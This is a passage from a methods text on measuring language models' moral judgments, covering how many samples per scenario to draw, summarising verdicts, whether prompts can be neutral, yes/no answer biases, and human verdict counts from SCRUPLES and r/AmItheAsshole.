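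Early stopping also distorts the response probability. If the rule stops the tuition question at 4 of 4, the estimate is 1.00, even for a model whose true probability is 0.85. A better plan for a baseline is to draw 20 samples for every scenario, then add batches only where the lead is unclear, up to a fixed limit. A researcher who only wants the most common verdict can safely stop once the remaining samples can't change it, for instance when one verdict reaches 11 out of a planned 20. In *From Discovery to Decision*, this rule saved 22.3% of requests on multiple-choice questions compared with always drawing 16 samples. Aggarwal and colleagues' rule saved 40.8% but changed 0.30% of the final answers.

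### What three, fifteen or twenty samples can support

Three samples per scenario is common because it requires few model calls. But the Wilson interval for 3 out of 3 runs from 0.44 to 1, so even a unanimous result doesn't rule out that the model would give the other answer slightly more often. Madur, who used three, describes them as a check on noise in individual calls and not as a study of how the model's answers vary. Over thousands of scenarios, three samples each can precisely estimate the average rate at which a model's answers to the same scenario differ, but they can't reliably identify which scenarios have unstable answers.

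van Nuenen and Sachdeva did both. They took three samples for each of their 2,939 scenarios, and 15 for a random 200 on which they wanted to measure the spread of verdicts. A unanimous 15 gives an interval from 0.80 to 1, which is enough to call a scenario one-sided. As the error table shows, it isn't enough to settle a 60–40 split.

With 20 samples, a unanimous result gives an interval of 0.84 to 1 for the answer's probability, and an even split gives 0.30 to 0.70. Wang and Koch used 20 samples for the one model whose token probabilities they couldn't read. That is enough to distinguish a strong leaning from a mixed one, but not a probability of 0.85 from one of 0.75.

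Another option is to draw one model sample per human judgment, which means 32 for the brother's tuition dilemma. This makes the two sets of counts easy to compare, but there is no statistical reason to stop at 32. The uncertainty in the difference between the model and people comes from both samples, and the human sample is fixed once the survey is over. The standard error of the difference is about 12 percentage points with 20 model samples and about 11 with 32, and it would still be about 9 with an unlimited number. If a dilemma has several hundred human answers, a small number of model samples would account for most of the uncertainty, so matching the human number makes more sense.

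### Ties, missing answers and more than two verdicts

Three samples sorted into five labels can produce three different labels, leaving no most common label. van Nuenen and Sachdeva excluded the 40 scenarios where this happened, about 1.4% of the total. These scenarios are among those where the model is least settled, so excluding them makes it look slightly steadier than it is. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) breaks ties with a coin toss in its analysis of majority votes, which keeps every scenario but can make the model's judgment appear to flip when nothing has changed. Drawing more samples is better, and a tie that persists is best recorded as a tie.

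With more than two verdicts, the modal judgment depends on how finely the researcher divides them. Suppose 20 samples on the tuition question use the Reddit labels and come out as 8 YTA, 7 NTA and 5 NAH. The modal label is YTA, which blames the narrator, although 12 of the 20 samples put no blame on him. Either grouping is reasonable, but the researcher should choose one before seeing the counts so that she can't pick whichever gives the answer she expected. Liu and colleagues' gap Δ between YTA and NTA is only 0.05, so these samples are very weak evidence that YTA is the model's most likely label, even if 20 seems like enough.

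A refusal, unlike an unreadable answer, is a response to the scenario, so it belongs in the counts as its own category. If a model refuses 9 times, answers "acceptable" 7 times and "unacceptable" 4 times, its most frequent response is a refusal, and reporting only "acceptable, 7 of 11" leaves out the main finding. That share is still useful as a second figure, with a wide interval because it rests on only 11 samples. The label INFO is an allowed answer that asks for more information, so it doesn't count as a refusal, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva keep it as a fifth category.

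An unreadable answer usually reflects a fault in the format or the connection. Madur lost 37 of 3,000 calls this way and excluded them. Losing 1.2% of calls does little harm overall, but when a scenario has only three samples, losing one leaves two, which can tie. Repeating the failed request replaces the lost sample without biasing the result, provided the failures are unrelated to the verdict. Sometimes they are related, because a model may be more likely to break the required format when it qualifies its answer.

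A simple way to check whether missing answers could change the modal judgment is to assign them all to the runner-up. With 14 "acceptable", 3 "unacceptable" and 3 unreadable answers, the worst case is 14 to 6, so the mode among the 20 samples stays the same. With counts of 9, 8 and 3, the runner-up could lead 11 to 9. *Which Answers Agree?* makes a related comparison by scoring invalid outputs once as abstentions and once as a single wrong answer. Invalid outputs shouldn't be eligible to be the mode, because unrelated failures counted as one answer can outnumber a real verdict.

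### When the answer is a rating

Some studies ask for a rating instead of a verdict. Researchers can then summarize the ratings with the median (the middle rating when all are put in order) or the mean, instead of the mode. When the ratings cluster around one point, the three are close and the choice hardly matters, but they can differ widely when there are two clusters.

Suppose the model rates the refusal to pay from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely acceptable), and 20 samples give 8 ratings of 2, 7 ratings of 6 and 5 ratings of 7. The refusal looks wrong by the mode, which is 2, but acceptable by the median, which is 6. The mean is 4.65, which looks close to neutral, though no sample gave a 4 or a 5. Only the full set of counts shows that the model alternates between two fairly firm answers.

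The mode does badly here because the 12 ratings on the acceptable side are split between two neighbouring points. The median avoids this by using the order of the ratings, but it would jump from 6 to 2 if three of those 12 moved to the other side of the scale. The mean changes gradually, so it is the best of the three for detecting small shifts, but it treats every step on the scale as the same size.

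Wang and Koch's results show why a gradual measure is useful. They gave models an argument for a specific rating. When that rating was four or more points from a model's original answer, the model became barely more likely to choose it, but every model's mean rating still moved 7% to 24% of the way towards it. A researcher who checked only whether models adopted the suggested rating would have concluded that arguments for distant ratings have almost no effect.

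### More scenarios or more samples

With a budget of 1,000 requests, a researcher could ask about 1,000 scenarios once each or about 50 scenarios 20 times each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard statistical treatment of this choice to language model evaluation. Score each sample 1 if it says "acceptable" and 0 otherwise, then average over S scenarios with N samples each. The variance of that average is

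Var = (V_between + V_within / N) / S.

V_between is the variance of the response probabilities across scenarios. V_within is the average of p(1 − p), the variance between answers to the same scenario. More samples per scenario reduce only the second term, while more scenarios reduce both.

Miller considers a case where the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that V_between is 1/12 and V_within is 1/6. If the number of scenarios is fixed, taking two samples per scenario instead of one cuts the variance by a third, taking four cuts it by half, and taking more can never cut it by more than two-thirds. If the number of requests is fixed instead, the same values give the following results.

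| Scenarios × samples | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.6 points |
| 500 × 2 | 1.8 points |
| 200 × 5 | 2.4 points |
| 50 × 20 | 4.3 points |

For an overall average, one sample per scenario is the best use of the budget as long as there are more scenarios to add. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on MMLU, a large test of factual knowledge. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so it recommended spending the budget first on new questions, then on new wordings of the prompt, and only then on repeated calls.

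A baseline is usually meant to describe the model's judgment on each scenario, and one sample per scenario gives neither a usable modal judgment nor a measure of spread. A researcher who wants to know which dilemmas the model answers inconsistently therefore has to sample each one repeatedly. There is also no choice between more scenarios and more samples when the set of scenarios is fixed. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that if only those questions matter, the variation between questions is no longer a source of error. A claim about "these 50 dilemmas" then needs only the V_within term, while a claim about moral dilemmas in general also needs the between-question term and requires the 50 to resemble a random draw from a larger population, which hand-picked sets rarely do.

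Treating the 50 × 20 answers as 1,000 independent ones would understate the standard error, giving 1.6 points instead of 4.3. Several rewordings of one dilemma create the same problem, because they tend to get similar answers. Miller calls such groups clusters and found that accounting for them made the standard error up to three times as large on real benchmarks.

Lowering the temperature is no substitute for drawing more samples. In Miller's example, temperature 0 removes V_within but pushes every response probability to 0 or 1, which triples V_between from 1/12 to 1/4. With one sample per scenario, the total variance stays the same.

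Repeated sampling helps more when a study compares two conditions. If a researcher asks about the same scenarios with and without an added argument and takes the difference for each one, much of the variation between scenarios cancels out. This leaves mostly the randomness of the answers, which repetition reduces. Miller's formula shows that with 198 questions, going from one sample to ten in each condition lowers the smallest difference a study can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that the randomness of answers usually outweighed the variation between questions in paired comparisons. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, so this may not hold for moral dilemmas.

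Scenarios don't all need the same number of samples. Neyman allocation, a classical rule, gives each scenario a share proportional to the standard deviation of its answers, √(p(1 − p)). With 100 samples for three scenarios whose response probabilities are 0.5, 0.85 and 0.98, it assigns 50, 36 and 14. But the rule requires knowing the probabilities in advance. If they are estimated from a pilot of three samples per scenario, the answers to the 0.85 scenario will often be unanimous, and it would then receive no more samples. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a proof that a small pilot can make this rule less efficient than an equal split. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) instead used disagreements between repeated runs to tighten the confidence interval. On a coding benchmark, their intervals were narrower than those from plain random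 sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%.

### What the mode leaves out

An answer given in 11 of 20 samples and one given in all 20 are both the modal judgment, although their Wilson intervals, 0.34 to 0.74 and 0.84 to 1, don't overlap. The modal judgment can hide large differences between models and exaggerate small ones. Two models with response probabilities of 0.55 and 1 get the same modal judgment despite differing by 45 percentage points, while two models at 0.55 and 0.45 get opposite ones despite differing by only 10. Comparisons between models should therefore use the shares.

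The mode is still the right summary when the next step needs a single verdict. A study of flips needs a single starting verdict, and a dataset that records one label per scenario provides only that label for comparison. The mode also works for categories with no natural order, such as the Reddit labels, which have no meaningful mean or median. It is less sensitive to temperature than the shares are, at least for one-word answers, so it can be the only fair comparison between models measured at different temperatures. In all of these cases, the count should appear next to the verdict, as in "acceptable (17 of 20)", so that readers can see how strongly the samples support it.

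## Whether a prompt can be neutral

The 17 "acceptable" answers out of 20 came from one prompt. Calling them the model's baseline implies that the prompt didn't influence the verdict. A prompt that began "I think he's being selfish" plainly would influence it, and so would one that told the model to answer as a strict family counsellor. It's less clear whether any prompt can avoid this, because even wording with no moral content can change the verdict.

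### The argument for a neutral baseline

A model's verdict depends partly on dispositions from its training and partly on what the prompt supplies, such as the user's opinion, a persona (a character to play) or pressure to agree. If a researcher removes these, only the scenario and a request for a verdict remain. Neither gives the model a reason to prefer one answer, so any leaning in the samples must come from the model's own dispositions. Pollsters use the same reasoning when they ask "Is it acceptable for him to refuse?" instead of "Do you agree that he's being selfish?"

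The cues that Blandfort and colleagues added to their questions moved choices by 12 to 18 points, so a prompt without such cues is clearly the better reference point. But calling that prompt neutral also requires three assumptions: the scenario itself isn't slanted, only reasons can change a verdict (so wording and layout make no difference), and the model has a leaning that doesn't depend on how it is asked.

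### Stance inside the scenario

The largest test of these assumptions is van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of forum dilemmas. They collected 2,939 posts of at least 1,000 characters that appeared on r/AmItheAsshole between January and March 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in eleven ways, and four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) judged the rewritten posts at temperature 0.4. The models gave 129,156 judgments of the rewrites and 35,268 of the originals. Newer versions have since replaced all four judging models.

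| Change to the post | What Gemini did | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edit (3 versions) | Removed a minor sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one | 7.5% |
| Retelling (2 versions) | Removed the forum's jargon, and either kept the first person or switched to the third | 24.3% |
| Added cue (6 versions) | Inserted a sentence for or against the narrator | 10.8% |

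Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all kept the central conflict. One noted unintended changes in 19 posts, and the other in 8.

The added cues show how much a scenario's own wording can influence the verdict. When the narrator reported that most people thought he had overreacted, verdicts shifted 4.3 points towards blaming him. Adding a sentence in which he insisted that he had done nothing wrong also raised the share of verdicts against him, by 1.9 points. In one post, a narrator asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models at first found nobody at fault. After Gemini replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

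Not all of these flips are errors. A narrator who admits that he has behaved this way before gives evidence about himself, and a careful human judge might change her mind too. Real posts often contain such sentences, which makes a neutral baseline difficult. Even if the researcher's question is even-handed, the prompt as a whole is still slanted when the post's author spends three paragraphs defending himself. Rewriting posts as short scenarios removes some of this slant, but whoever rewrites them decides which facts to keep.

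### Changes that add no reason

Retelling the same events changed between 17.2% (for GPT-4.1) and 30.2% (for Qwen) of verdicts, which suggests that the verdicts don't depend only on reasons. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the changes to point of view. However, while third-person retellings changed 27.3% of verdicts, first-person retellings still changed 21.3%, and viewpoint can't explain those changes because the original posts were also in the first person. The prompts for the retellings also dropped the forum's jargon and labels, so models chose between answers such as "in the wrong" and "not in the wrong" instead of YTA and NTA. Most of the effect may therefore come from the wording of the question and its answers.

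They also varied how the prompt asked for a verdict (the elicitation protocol) while leaving the post unchanged. Their standard prompt asked for a label and then a one-paragraph explanation. One variant asked for the explanation first, and another moved the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt. In the last variant, the model received only the post, and a different model sorted its free-form reply into the five categories.

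| Model | Explanation first | Instructions in the system prompt | Post only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

These are the shares of verdicts that differed from those under the standard prompt. Each is higher than the share of scenarios on which the same model's verdicts varied when the prompt stayed the same, though the gap is sometimes small. With the instructions in the system prompt, the shares were 11% against 6% for Claude and 19% against 13% for DeepSeek. GPT-4.1 had the steadiest verdicts of the four models on repeated runs, yet 39% of them changed when the instructions moved to the system prompt. That variant also defines the labels in fewer words, according to the templates in the study's appendix. Still, no version of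 the instructions gave the models a new reason to blame anyone.

The protocol percentages probably overstate how often verdicts would change with ordinary posts. They come from 100 unedited posts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose, 25 for each of the four verdicts GPT-4.1 had given. In the full collection, 55.6% of verdicts put the fault on the other party. In the larger protocol sample, which included rewritten posts, that verdict changed under at least one protocol in 40.5% of cases, compared with about 80% for each of the other three. Weighting the four verdicts equally, as the sample did, gives an overall rate of about 71%, while weighting them by their frequency in the full collection gives about 58%. The protocol results therefore can't be compared directly with the 24.3% for retellings, which comes from the full collection.

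The post-only results are less reliable still, because the model that sorted the free-form replies agreed with one human rater on only 47.5% of a validation set and with another on 55.9%. It put 40% of replies under "no verdict", compared with 15% to 19% for the humans, so some of the 55% is sorting error. The direction of the change is easier to trust, because the sorting model agreed with people far better on whether a reply blamed the narrator at all. By that measure, there were 775 cases in which the narrator was blamed under the standard prompt but not in the free-form reply, and 100 cases of the reverse.

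With the standard prompt, the models blamed only the narrator in 38.2% of cases. When given the post without instructions, they did so in 9.2%, and about a fifth of the replies contained no verdict. The replies tended to be sympathetic and practical, like advice from a friend. This is a problem for the idea that removing things from a prompt makes it neutral, because the post alone is the barest possible prompt and it mostly produced advice. To get verdicts consistently, a researcher has to ask for them, and asking seems to make the models harsher.

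Longer reasoning doesn't solve this. When four reasoning models (o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude with extended thinking) were tested on the same protocol sample, 19.4% of their verdicts flipped.

### Text with no bearing on the dilemma

A prompt can also contain material unrelated to the scenario, such as remarks from earlier in a conversation. To test the effect of such material, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, assembled 60 "moral distractors". These were 30 short stories and 30 photographs, each set divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant items. A story might describe a picnic, getting ready for work, or a foul smell. In one experiment, the story came first, followed by the word "Later" and then the dilemma.

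The dilemmas in that experiment came from MoralChoice, Scherrer and colleagues' collection of scenarios in which a model picks one of two actions. When one action kept a moral rule and the other broke it, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the action that kept it. The largest average drop, more than 30 points, was in Llama-3.2-3B on scenarios with an obvious right answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run.

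Every kind of story, including the pleasant ones, lowered Llama's score. In every model, scores after unpleasant stories were at most about 10 points below scores after neutral ones. Most of Llama's drop therefore came from adding a story to the prompt, whatever its mood. The stories averaged 941 characters, far longer than a MoralChoice scenario. On forum posts averaging 2,158 characters, the largest effect Shaw and colleagues highlight was a 7.1-point rise in Gemma-3-4B's "everyone sucks here" verdicts. Three of the four text models had only three or four billion parameters. GPT-4.1, the one large model, showed no significant change in most comparisons, so the size of the effect in current large models is an open question.

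Telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant context didn't reliably reduce its effect, and it made Gemma and Llama more sensitive to it. So a researcher can't assume that adding "be objective" to a prompt makes it more neutral. Reasoning reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Qwen3-4B was supposed to make a choice, but in one reasoning trace it tried to predict how the user's bad experience with a messy roommate might affect what the user would do next.

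Every prompt also has to be written in some language, and the choice can affect the model's judgments. Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, gave four dilemmas to GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 in English and several other languages. For their baseline they stated no ethical principle, offered "should", "shouldn't" and "can't decide" in all six orders, and ran each order five times. They concluded that the models' moral leanings differed between languages, with GPT-4 the most consistent of the three. The models are long out of date, and machine translation may have altered the dilemmas, although Agarwal and colleagues translated them back into English to check. Even so, results from English prompts describe the model's judgments in English and may not hold in other languages.

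### Averaging over question forms

The usual reply to all this accepts that no single form is neutral. If each form pushes the verdict in some direction, a researcher can ask in many forms and let the pushes cancel. For moral questions, the idea goes back to the marginal action likelihood of Scherrer and colleagues, the average over their six question forms. Written out, it is

P̄(v | x) = Σ_f w(f) × P(v | f(x)),

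where f(x) is scenario x in question form f, and w(f) is the weight of that form, here 1/6. The three templates behind the forms are called A/B, Repeat and Compare (A/B, for example, presents the two actions as lettered options). Scherrer and colleagues sampled 28 models at temperature 1, taking ten responses per form for 680 ambiguous scenarios and five per form for 687 clear-cut ones. Fixed rules then matched each response to an action.

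They paired the average with a measure called question-form consistency, to show any disagreement that the average hides. It is 1 minus the mean divergence between each form's response probabilities and the average over all forms. The result is 1 if every form gives the same probabilities, and 0 if half the forms always give one verdict and half always give the other. For the three response probabilities in the earlier tuition example (0.85, 0.70 and 0.40), it is 0.89, which is close to 1 even though the modal judgment changes from one form to the next.

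On the clear-cut scenarios, the consistency measure separated two problems that looked similar when results were averaged across question forms. Several small OpenAI models looked unsure of the obvious answer, but they were fairly certain under each form and gave different answers under different forms. Three other small models, one from Google and two from BigScience, were uncertain under every form.

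Scherrer and colleagues handled refusals less well. Some models declined to answer, so the researchers added an instruction not to reply that a language model can't answer moral questions, which is itself a mild form of pressure. If a model still gave no valid answer to one form of a question, the researchers entered 0.5 for that form, so a refusal can't be distinguished from an even split between the two actions.

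A harder problem is deciding which differences between prompts to average over. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* applied the same estimator to 22 newer models, then changed the scenarios themselves. One change spelled out the good that breaking a rule would do, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third turned a stranger into a relative. Most of these changes made models 5 to 15 points more likely to break the rule, even after averaging over the six forms.

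Few people would want to average over whether the victim is a stranger or one's own child, because that difference matters on many moral views. At the other extreme, nobody thinks option order matters morally. Vivid description and point of view fall in between. One person may think the phrase "terrified screams" only makes the existing facts easier to appreciate, while another may call it manipulation. Choosing which factors to average over therefore requires a judgment about what is morally irrelevant, which can't be derived from statistics.

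Averaging over several forms of a prompt cancels only the effects that those forms balance. Presenting two options in both orders balances a tendency to choose the first one. But if every template asks whether the man may refuse, and none asks whether he is forbidden to, a tendency to answer "yes" will bias the average.

### Separating the stance from the form

Answers to yes-or-no questions are especially hard to interpret. If a model answers "yes" when asked whether it approves of refusing to pay, it may favour refusing, it may tend to produce the word "yes", or it may tend to pick whichever option comes first. Huang designed an experiment to separate these explanations, using 20 established dilemmas on subjects such as sacrificing one person for several and assisted dying. It tested ten models in 23 configurations that differed in how much the model reasoned, for a total of 1.35 million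 trials. The experiment built on the yes-no bias that Cheung, Maier and Lieder described in 2025, in which models often give the same answer when asked whether they approve of an action and, separately, whether they oppose it.

The basic unit is a pair of questions about the same decision that differ in one respect. On the tuition question, one form asks "Do you approve of his refusing?" and the other "Do you oppose his refusing?" A "yes" to the first and a "no" to the second both favour refusal. Let p₊ be the probability of an answer favouring refusal when that answer is "yes", and p₋ the probability when it is "no". Then

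z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋.

Both z and b run from −1 to 1. The stance z is positive if the model favours refusal overall, and b is positive if the form pulls it towards "yes". In an invented example, the model answers "yes" to the approval question with probability 0.85 and "no" to the opposition question with probability 0.55, so z = 0.40 and b = 0.30. The average of the two probabilities, 0.70, is z rescaled to run from 0 to 1, since (1 + 0.40)/2 = 0.70. A pull towards "yes" that raises the first probability by 0.15 and lowers the second by 0.15 leaves their sum unchanged and adds 0.30 to their difference.

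To separate the effect of the word from that of its position, Huang printed the options in both orders, "yes or no" and "no or yes". Half the sum of the two values of b measures the effect of the word, and half the difference measures the effect of the position. Huang also used forms that replaced the words with letters, as in "A for yes or B for no", and varied which letter meant "yes". These forms can reveal another possible bias, toward the affirmative verdict itself, regardless of its letter or position.

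| Model, without reasoning | Apparent bias (b, "yes" printed first) | Due to the word | Due to position | Attachment to the affirmative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

An average of −0.91 means that Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to almost everything. Asked whether it approved, it answered "no", and asked whether it opposed, it usually answered "no" again. The word accounts for most of this. The rest comes from a pull towards whichever option was printed last, and the figures imply that the bias shrinks to −0.49 when "no" comes first. The attachment to the affirmative verdict is indistinguishable from zero. (The Claude rows rest on somewhat less data than planned, because some answers couldn't be decoded.)

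For a model like this, balancing the two questions removes the bias but also most of the information. By definition, |z| + |b| cannot exceed 1. With an average b of −0.91, the average size of z is at most 0.09, so the balanced response probabilities lie, on average, within five points of an even split. A researcher who used only these probabilities would report that Sonnet 4.5 was almost indifferent about nearly every dilemma, even though its numerical ratings of the same dilemmas varied widely. Balancing works best when the bias is moderate, and a very large |b| is a reason to change the question.

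Luna, a model from OpenAI, has the opposite problem. Its apparent bias is close to zero, so a researcher who compared only the approval and opposition questions would count it among the least biased models in the study. But when letters replaced words as labels, it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. On a dilemma where it otherwise had no leaning, it would choose that verdict about 71% of the time. It favoured the affirmative verdict with every set of labels and at every reasoning level Huang tested, by between 0.16 and 0.42.

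The main experiment reversed the question only by swapping "approve" for "oppose". In a follow-up, each pair asked about the two opposite actions instead, for example "Should he refuse?" and "Should he pay?" Luna's attachment fell from 0.42 to between 0.07 and 0.13, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The 0.42 is therefore a property of Luna combined with one kind of question, and even a carefully crossed design can give results that depend on how it reverses the question.

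Indecision probably doesn't explain most of Sonnet 4.5's result, although Huang concedes that yes-or-no data can't fully rule it out. An undecided respondent neither approves nor opposes, and so would answer "no" to both questions without being biased. Huang gives three reasons to doubt this explanation. When models answered the same dilemmas in their own words, they nearly always chose a side. The tendency to answer "no" largely disappeared when letters replaced the words, a change that wouldn't make an undecided respondent any less undecided. And GPT-5.4-mini, which was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas, had a word bias of only −0.03.

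The form of the question matters most when a model is near an even split between verdicts. On those dilemmas the two questions in a pair gave different verdicts, while on dilemmas with a strong leaning they gave the same verdict and b was near zero. A set of easy dilemmas can therefore make any model look unbiased. Reasoning reduced bias in some cases. With a reasoning budget, Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias moved 0.70 closer to zero, and Luna's bias toward the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.22 at high effort. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, maximum reasoning removed the effect of position but not the effect of the word.

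### Answers without options

A researcher can avoid any effect of the answer options by removing them. Huang asked models, in twelve different phrasings, to state in their own words what they would do, and had two other models sort the replies by the chosen course of action. Both sorters judged that 97.5% of the 23,035 replies committed to a course. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored, and every disagreement was about whether a reply had committed to any course.

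Huang checked these decisions against the models' separate ratings of the two courses. The models rated each course on scales from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, with three wordings, and the high end meant acceptable in some prompts and unacceptable in others. The difference between the two courses' average ratings gives a stance from −1 to 1. For each of 21 configurations, Huang correlated the free-text decisions with the ratings across dilemmas, and the median correlation was 0.87. The balanced yes-or-no stances correlated with the free-text decisions just as strongly.

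This agreement is the best evidence that the models have a leaning to measure. If verdicts depended only on the form of the question, we would not expect three such different methods to rank the dilemmas similarly. But correlation measures the pattern across dilemmas, so two methods can correlate at 0.87 and still give different response probabilities for the same dilemma. The dilemmas are also well known and may have been in the models' training data.

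The ratings and the verdicts also measure slightly different things. If a model rates refusing to pay at 0.75 and paying at 0.95, the stance is −0.20, in favour of paying, even though the model rates refusing as acceptable. Likewise, "What would you do?", one of the twelve phrasings, is a question about a decision. For a baseline about acceptability, the free-text prompt should be about acceptability too.

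These results seem to conflict with those of van Nuenen and Sachdeva, whose free-form replies often contained no verdict and rarely blamed the narrator. The prompts explain much of the difference. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's contained only the post, while one of Huang's began "You must decide." A prompt can omit the answer options and still require an answer, and the request for a decision appears to affect how often models take a side more than the options do. The material also differed. The writer of a forum post is usually the person asking for judgment, which is more reason for a kind reply.

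### What "neutral" can mean

Every prompt in these studies had a particular form, as any prompt must. A researcher can still show that a baseline is balanced over stated factors. Others can check a claim such as "neutral with respect to option order, letter and question direction" because it names what varied and implies that everything else stayed fixed. Any factor not listed, such as the language or the narrator's point of view, remains part of what the baseline measures.

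This weaker sense is enough for most uses. In a study of persuasion, the baseline and the test prompt can share every fixed feature, so only the argument differs. A comparison with people is more demanding. If the 32 people in the tuition example all saw one wording, the closest comparison is with the model's answer to that wording, and the balanced figure shows how much the result depends on the wording.

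Some features of a prompt can't be balanced, so they have to be chosen. The template below uses the third person, so that no user seems to be seeking reassurance, and describes the events without anyone's opinion of them. It asks for a verdict directly and has no system prompt.

> A man's brother asks him to pay for graduate school. The man refuses. Is it acceptable for him to refuse? Answer only with a single letter: A for yes or B for no.

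The variants differ in whether the question asks "acceptable" or "unacceptable", which letter means "yes", and which option comes first. "Acceptable" and "unacceptable" work better here than "approve" and "oppose" because it is harder to reject both terms. The eight combinations are listed below, with invented counts out of 20 samples each. The first combination gives 17 out of 20, as before.

| Question | Options as printed | Answer that means "acceptable" | "Acceptable" verdicts |
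|---|---|---|---|
| Is it acceptable? | A for yes or B for no | A, printed first | 17 of 20 |
| Is it acceptable? | B for no or A for yes | A, printed second | 16 of 20 |
| Is it acceptable? | B for yes or A for no | B, printed first | 15 of 20 |
| Is it acceptable? | A for no or B for yes | B, printed second | 14 of 20 |
| Is it unacceptable? | A for yes or B for no | B, printed second | 10 of 20 |
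| Is it unacceptable? | B for no or A for yes | B, printed first | 12 of 20 |
| Is it unacceptable? | B for yes or A for no | A, printed second | 11 of 20 |
| Is it unacceptable? | A for no or B for yes | A, printed first | 13 of 20 |

Of the 160 verdicts, 108 are "acceptable", so the balanced response probability is 0.675, well below the 0.85 from the first form alone. The share is 62/80 when the question uses the word "acceptable" and 46/80 when it uses "unacceptable", a difference of 0.20 in favour of the affirmative verdict. Labelling a verdict A raises its share by 0.075, as does listing it first. The standard error of each difference is about 0.07, so the effect favouring the affirmative is probably real, but the other two could easily be chance.

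If 160 requests per scenario are too many, taking five samples of each form reduces the total to 40. Five samples are too few to judge any single form, but every comparison between halves of the table still has 20 samples on each side. Dropping some forms to save money is riskier because the remaining forms may no longer be balanced.

Two additional prompts can reveal effects that the table does not cover. One reverses the question differently, for example "Does he have a duty to pay?", because Luna's bias depended on how the question was reversed. The other asks the model to say in its own words whether refusing is acceptable and to commit to an answer, which a second model then classifies. If either prompt produces a figure clearly different from 0.675, the report should give both figures. An entry for the tuition question would read: "acceptable" in 0.675 of 160 samples, balanced over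 question direction, letter and order, with results for single forms ranging from 0.50 to 0.85.

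## Human judgment distributions in SCRUPLES and the Moral Dilemma Dataset

A human reference distribution is the share of people who gave each verdict on a scenario. For example, 19 out of 32 people called it acceptable to refuse to pay a brother's tuition. Researchers can take these shares from an existing dataset instead of running a survey for every scenario. SCRUPLES and the Moral Dilemma Dataset both contain verdict counts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole. SCRUPLES covers many more posts, but most of its posts have only a few votes.

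### What SCRUPLES counts

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) contains two collections. The larger, the Anecdotes, has 32,766 forum posts from November 2018 to April 2019, with 626,714 judgments. Each judgment is a comment replying directly to a post, and a program searched these comments for the forum's five labels and counted them. In a subset of 2,500 posts, 54.4% of judgments were NTA (the other party is at fault), 29.8% YTA (the narrator), 8.9% NAH (nobody), 4.8% ESH (everyone) and 2.1% INFO (more information needed).

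Users sometimes edit their posts after reading the replies, so Lourie and colleagues used the original text, which a bot preserves in the comments. They also checked 625 comments by hand and found that the program had detected 94% of the NTA verdicts but only 86% of the NAH and 78% of the INFO verdicts, so the rarer labels are slightly undercounted.

Posts average 19 judgments, but the median is eight because a few posts attract thousands. In one post, the narrator closes the door on an insurance salesperson before he can speak, and all seven voters side with the narrator. The Wilson interval for 7 out of 7 runs from 0.65 to 1, so about a third of potential voters could still disagree. The interval for a 4–4 split runs from 0.22 to 0.78. The Anecdotes can show how often people disagree across the forum, but for most single posts they give only a rough estimate of the split.

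Small vote counts also make agreement look higher than it is. The consensus level is the share of people who hold the majority verdict, so its true value is 0.5 when opinion is evenly divided. In that case, chance raises the average observed level to 0.64 with eight votes and to 0.57 with 32.

For the smaller collection, the Dilemmas, Lourie and colleagues took short descriptions of actions from the post titles, paired them at random, and asked five paid workers which action in each of 10,000 pairs was less ethical. In one pair, the actions were "putting parsley on my roommates scrambled eggs" and asking a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in a library. All five workers chose the library request, but they may all have thought it was acceptable, so the Dilemmas can't provide a reference distribution for a question about acceptability.

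The choice of workers may also have reduced disagreement. Lourie and colleagues screened workers for reliability, measured by their agreement with others, so someone with unusual moral views could score badly. For a separate analysis, they gave 20 of the pairs to 1,000 additional people. With that many answers, the standard error of a share is at most 1.6 percentage points, far smaller than for most of the Anecdotes.

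### The best score that disagreement allows

If 19 of 32 people answer "acceptable", a model that predicts one verdict for everyone will be wrong about at least 13 of them. Lourie and colleagues therefore estimated the best score any predictor could achieve, which they call BEST. They imagine an oracle that has the probability of each label for each post, but not the individual votes.

The oracle's probabilities are unknown, so the method infers them from the votes. It treats the votes on post i as independent draws with label probabilities p_i, and assumes that these probabilities vary between posts according to a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two labels. It first finds the Dirichlet parameters α that best fit the whole dataset. Then, for a post with vote counts Y_i,

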